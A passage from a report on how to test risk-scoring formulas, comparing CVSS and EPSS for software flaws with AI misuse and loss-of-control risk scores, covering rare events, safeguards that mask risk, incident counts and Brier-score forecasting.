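These results test the whole score, so a failure might come from the inputs or from the formula. The data provide little evidence about how well CVSS combines its three kinds of loss, because confidentiality, integrity and availability had the same rating in 78% of the exploited flaws, either all partial or all complete. Leaving out availability changed the impact score by less than 1% on average. When inputs are this closely correlated, noisy-OR, the average and the maximum would give much the same ranking.

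A researcher can test a formula separately by keeping the inputs and changing only how they combine. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) does roughly this by estimating a new measure from the same CVSS inputs, based on a trade-off between a flaw's impact and its complexity. Patching by this measure reduced risk at least as much as current best practice, with about half as many patches. The inputs evidently contained useful information that the standard score was losing.

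#### Learning the rule from attacks

With enough data on outcomes, developers can fit a scoring formula to the data instead of choosing one in advance. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version had only 16 variables so that it would work in a spreadsheet, while the second, from March 2022, used machine learning with more than 1,000.

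A learned model can find interactions that a designer would miss, such as an input that matters only for one kind of software. It can also fit chance patterns in its data, so a fair test needs later attacks that were absent from its training data. EPSS has plenty of data to learn from, as *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 flaws every month. The paper compares EPSS with CVSS at equal coverage, which is fair because any score can raise its coverage by flagging more flaws.

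Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version for 15 June 2026 and claimed a 23% improvement over the fourth. The company helped create EPSS, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. EPSS predicts only whether an attack will happen, so a user who cares about damage still has to choose a rule for combining its probability with severity.

### Why AI misuse is harder to check

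#### Too few catastrophes

Waiting for rare events reveals little about whether a risk estimate is right. GovAI estimated the annual chance of an engineered epidemic at 0.16% without the AI help it modelled and 1.1% with it. Ten years with no such epidemic would be 98% likely at the lower rate and 90% likely at the higher one, so that outcome would favour the lower rate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

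#### Models that change

Researchers can test EPSS by comparing this month's predictions with next month's attacks on the same flaw. AI risk scores are harder to test this way because a developer may replace a model, change its safeguards or give it new tools before a year of outcomes has accumulated. Pooling outcomes from several versions gives more data but assumes that one rule fits them all. Researchers should at least record which version, tools and safeguards each outcome refers to.

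#### Scores that prevent what they predict

A useful risk score can look useless if developers respond to high scores by adding safeguards that prevent the predicted incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of high-scoring systems and 3% of low-scoring ones would be involved in a serious incident each year. If safeguards prevent 90% of the incidents among high-scoring systems, their rate falls to about 2%, below that of the low-scoring systems.

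| | Without added safeguards | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring systems | 20% | 2% |
| Low-scoring systems | 3% | 3% |

Anyone who trained a new rule on these records would conclude that a high score means lower risk, and might recommend removing the safeguards. Recording which systems have safeguards helps, but it isn't enough if every high-scoring system has them. Contained tests with the safeguards off can supply the missing data. Researchers can also compare systems just above and just below the threshold, which should be similar except for the safeguards. That comparison estimates what the safeguards achieve near the threshold, but it can't show which formula should set the threshold.

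#### Incident records and forecasts

Incident databases can show that a kind of harm happens and roughly what it involves. They rarely show how often it happens, because most don't record how many people used the system, and a famous chatbot will attract more reports than an obscure one. Two independent databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing. If one has 200 incidents, another has 150 and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000. The true total is probably higher, since both databases are likely to include incidents that make the news.

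Researchers can test composition rules by forecasting more frequent events. For example, they could turn each rule's scores into probabilities that someone will publish a working way round a model's safeguards within 30 days, then compare the rules' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If such events happen 10% of the time, always forecasting 10% scores 0.09 on average, and always forecasting 30% scores 0.13.

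With enough forecasts, the researcher can also check calibration, which is whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. This is a good test of a rule for common misuse. The researcher has to judge whether a rule that passes would also work for catastrophes, because the people who publish jailbreaks are mostly not the people who would attempt mass murder.

### Better decisions

An accurate score may still not help anyone, for instance if it only confirms what a team already knew. The cleanest test would give some teams the score and others the same facts without it, then compare how much harm each group prevents for the same budget. A test of the composition rule would give every team a score computed from the same inputs, using the sum for some teams and the product for others.

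Studies of patching policies come close to testing a composition rule. In Allodi and Massacci's counts, a company that fixes flaws scoring 9 or more makes about 11 fixes for each flaw that attackers exploited. Extending the policy to flaws scoring 6 or more adds 20,858 fixes and covers 393 more exploited flaws, or about 53 fixes for each one. A manager couldn't learn this from the score alone. But the calculation assumes that people follow the policy and that every exploited flaw is equally harmful.

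Few tests of AI risk scores go beyond surveys. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who used the systemic-risk dashboard, and only 10 said they understood what the score doesn't represent. The survey measured what people said about their own understanding and didn't include a decision for them to make.

### Tests of AI schemes

For the AI schemes in the earlier sections, no published test compares the scheme's formula with a rival formula on real outcomes. Work since 2024 has mostly added new inputs, such as the agent traits in AIVSS. The mitigation factor in AIVSS is still based on its designers' consensus. The loss-of-control score predicted simulated failures, but its designers didn't report comparing it with a formula that adds the inputs.

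*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) gives three ways to combine the likelihood *l* and severity *s* of a medical AI risk: their average, their product *l* × *s*, and *l* × *s*², which gives severity more influence. The choice of formula can easily change which risk ranks higher. In an invented case, a risk with a likelihood of 0.8 and a severity of 0.3 scores higher than one with a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 0.7 under the average (0.55 to 0.50) and the product (0.24 to 0.21), but lower under the third formula (0.07 to 0.15).

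The experiment, however, used 810 randomly generated artificial problems to measure how well three programs could find risk levels that met a set of ethical requirements. The results show which formula is easier to compute with, but a panel of experts still chooses the formula for a real medical system.

Some tests would need no new data. CORTEX's designers could recalculate their 29 scores under several formulas and publish the range of ranks each one receives. Huang and colleagues already have a failure rate and values for motive, capability and evasion for each of their 13 models, so they could compare the product with a sum and a minimum. However, the models are probably too similar for this comparison to distinguish the product from the sum.
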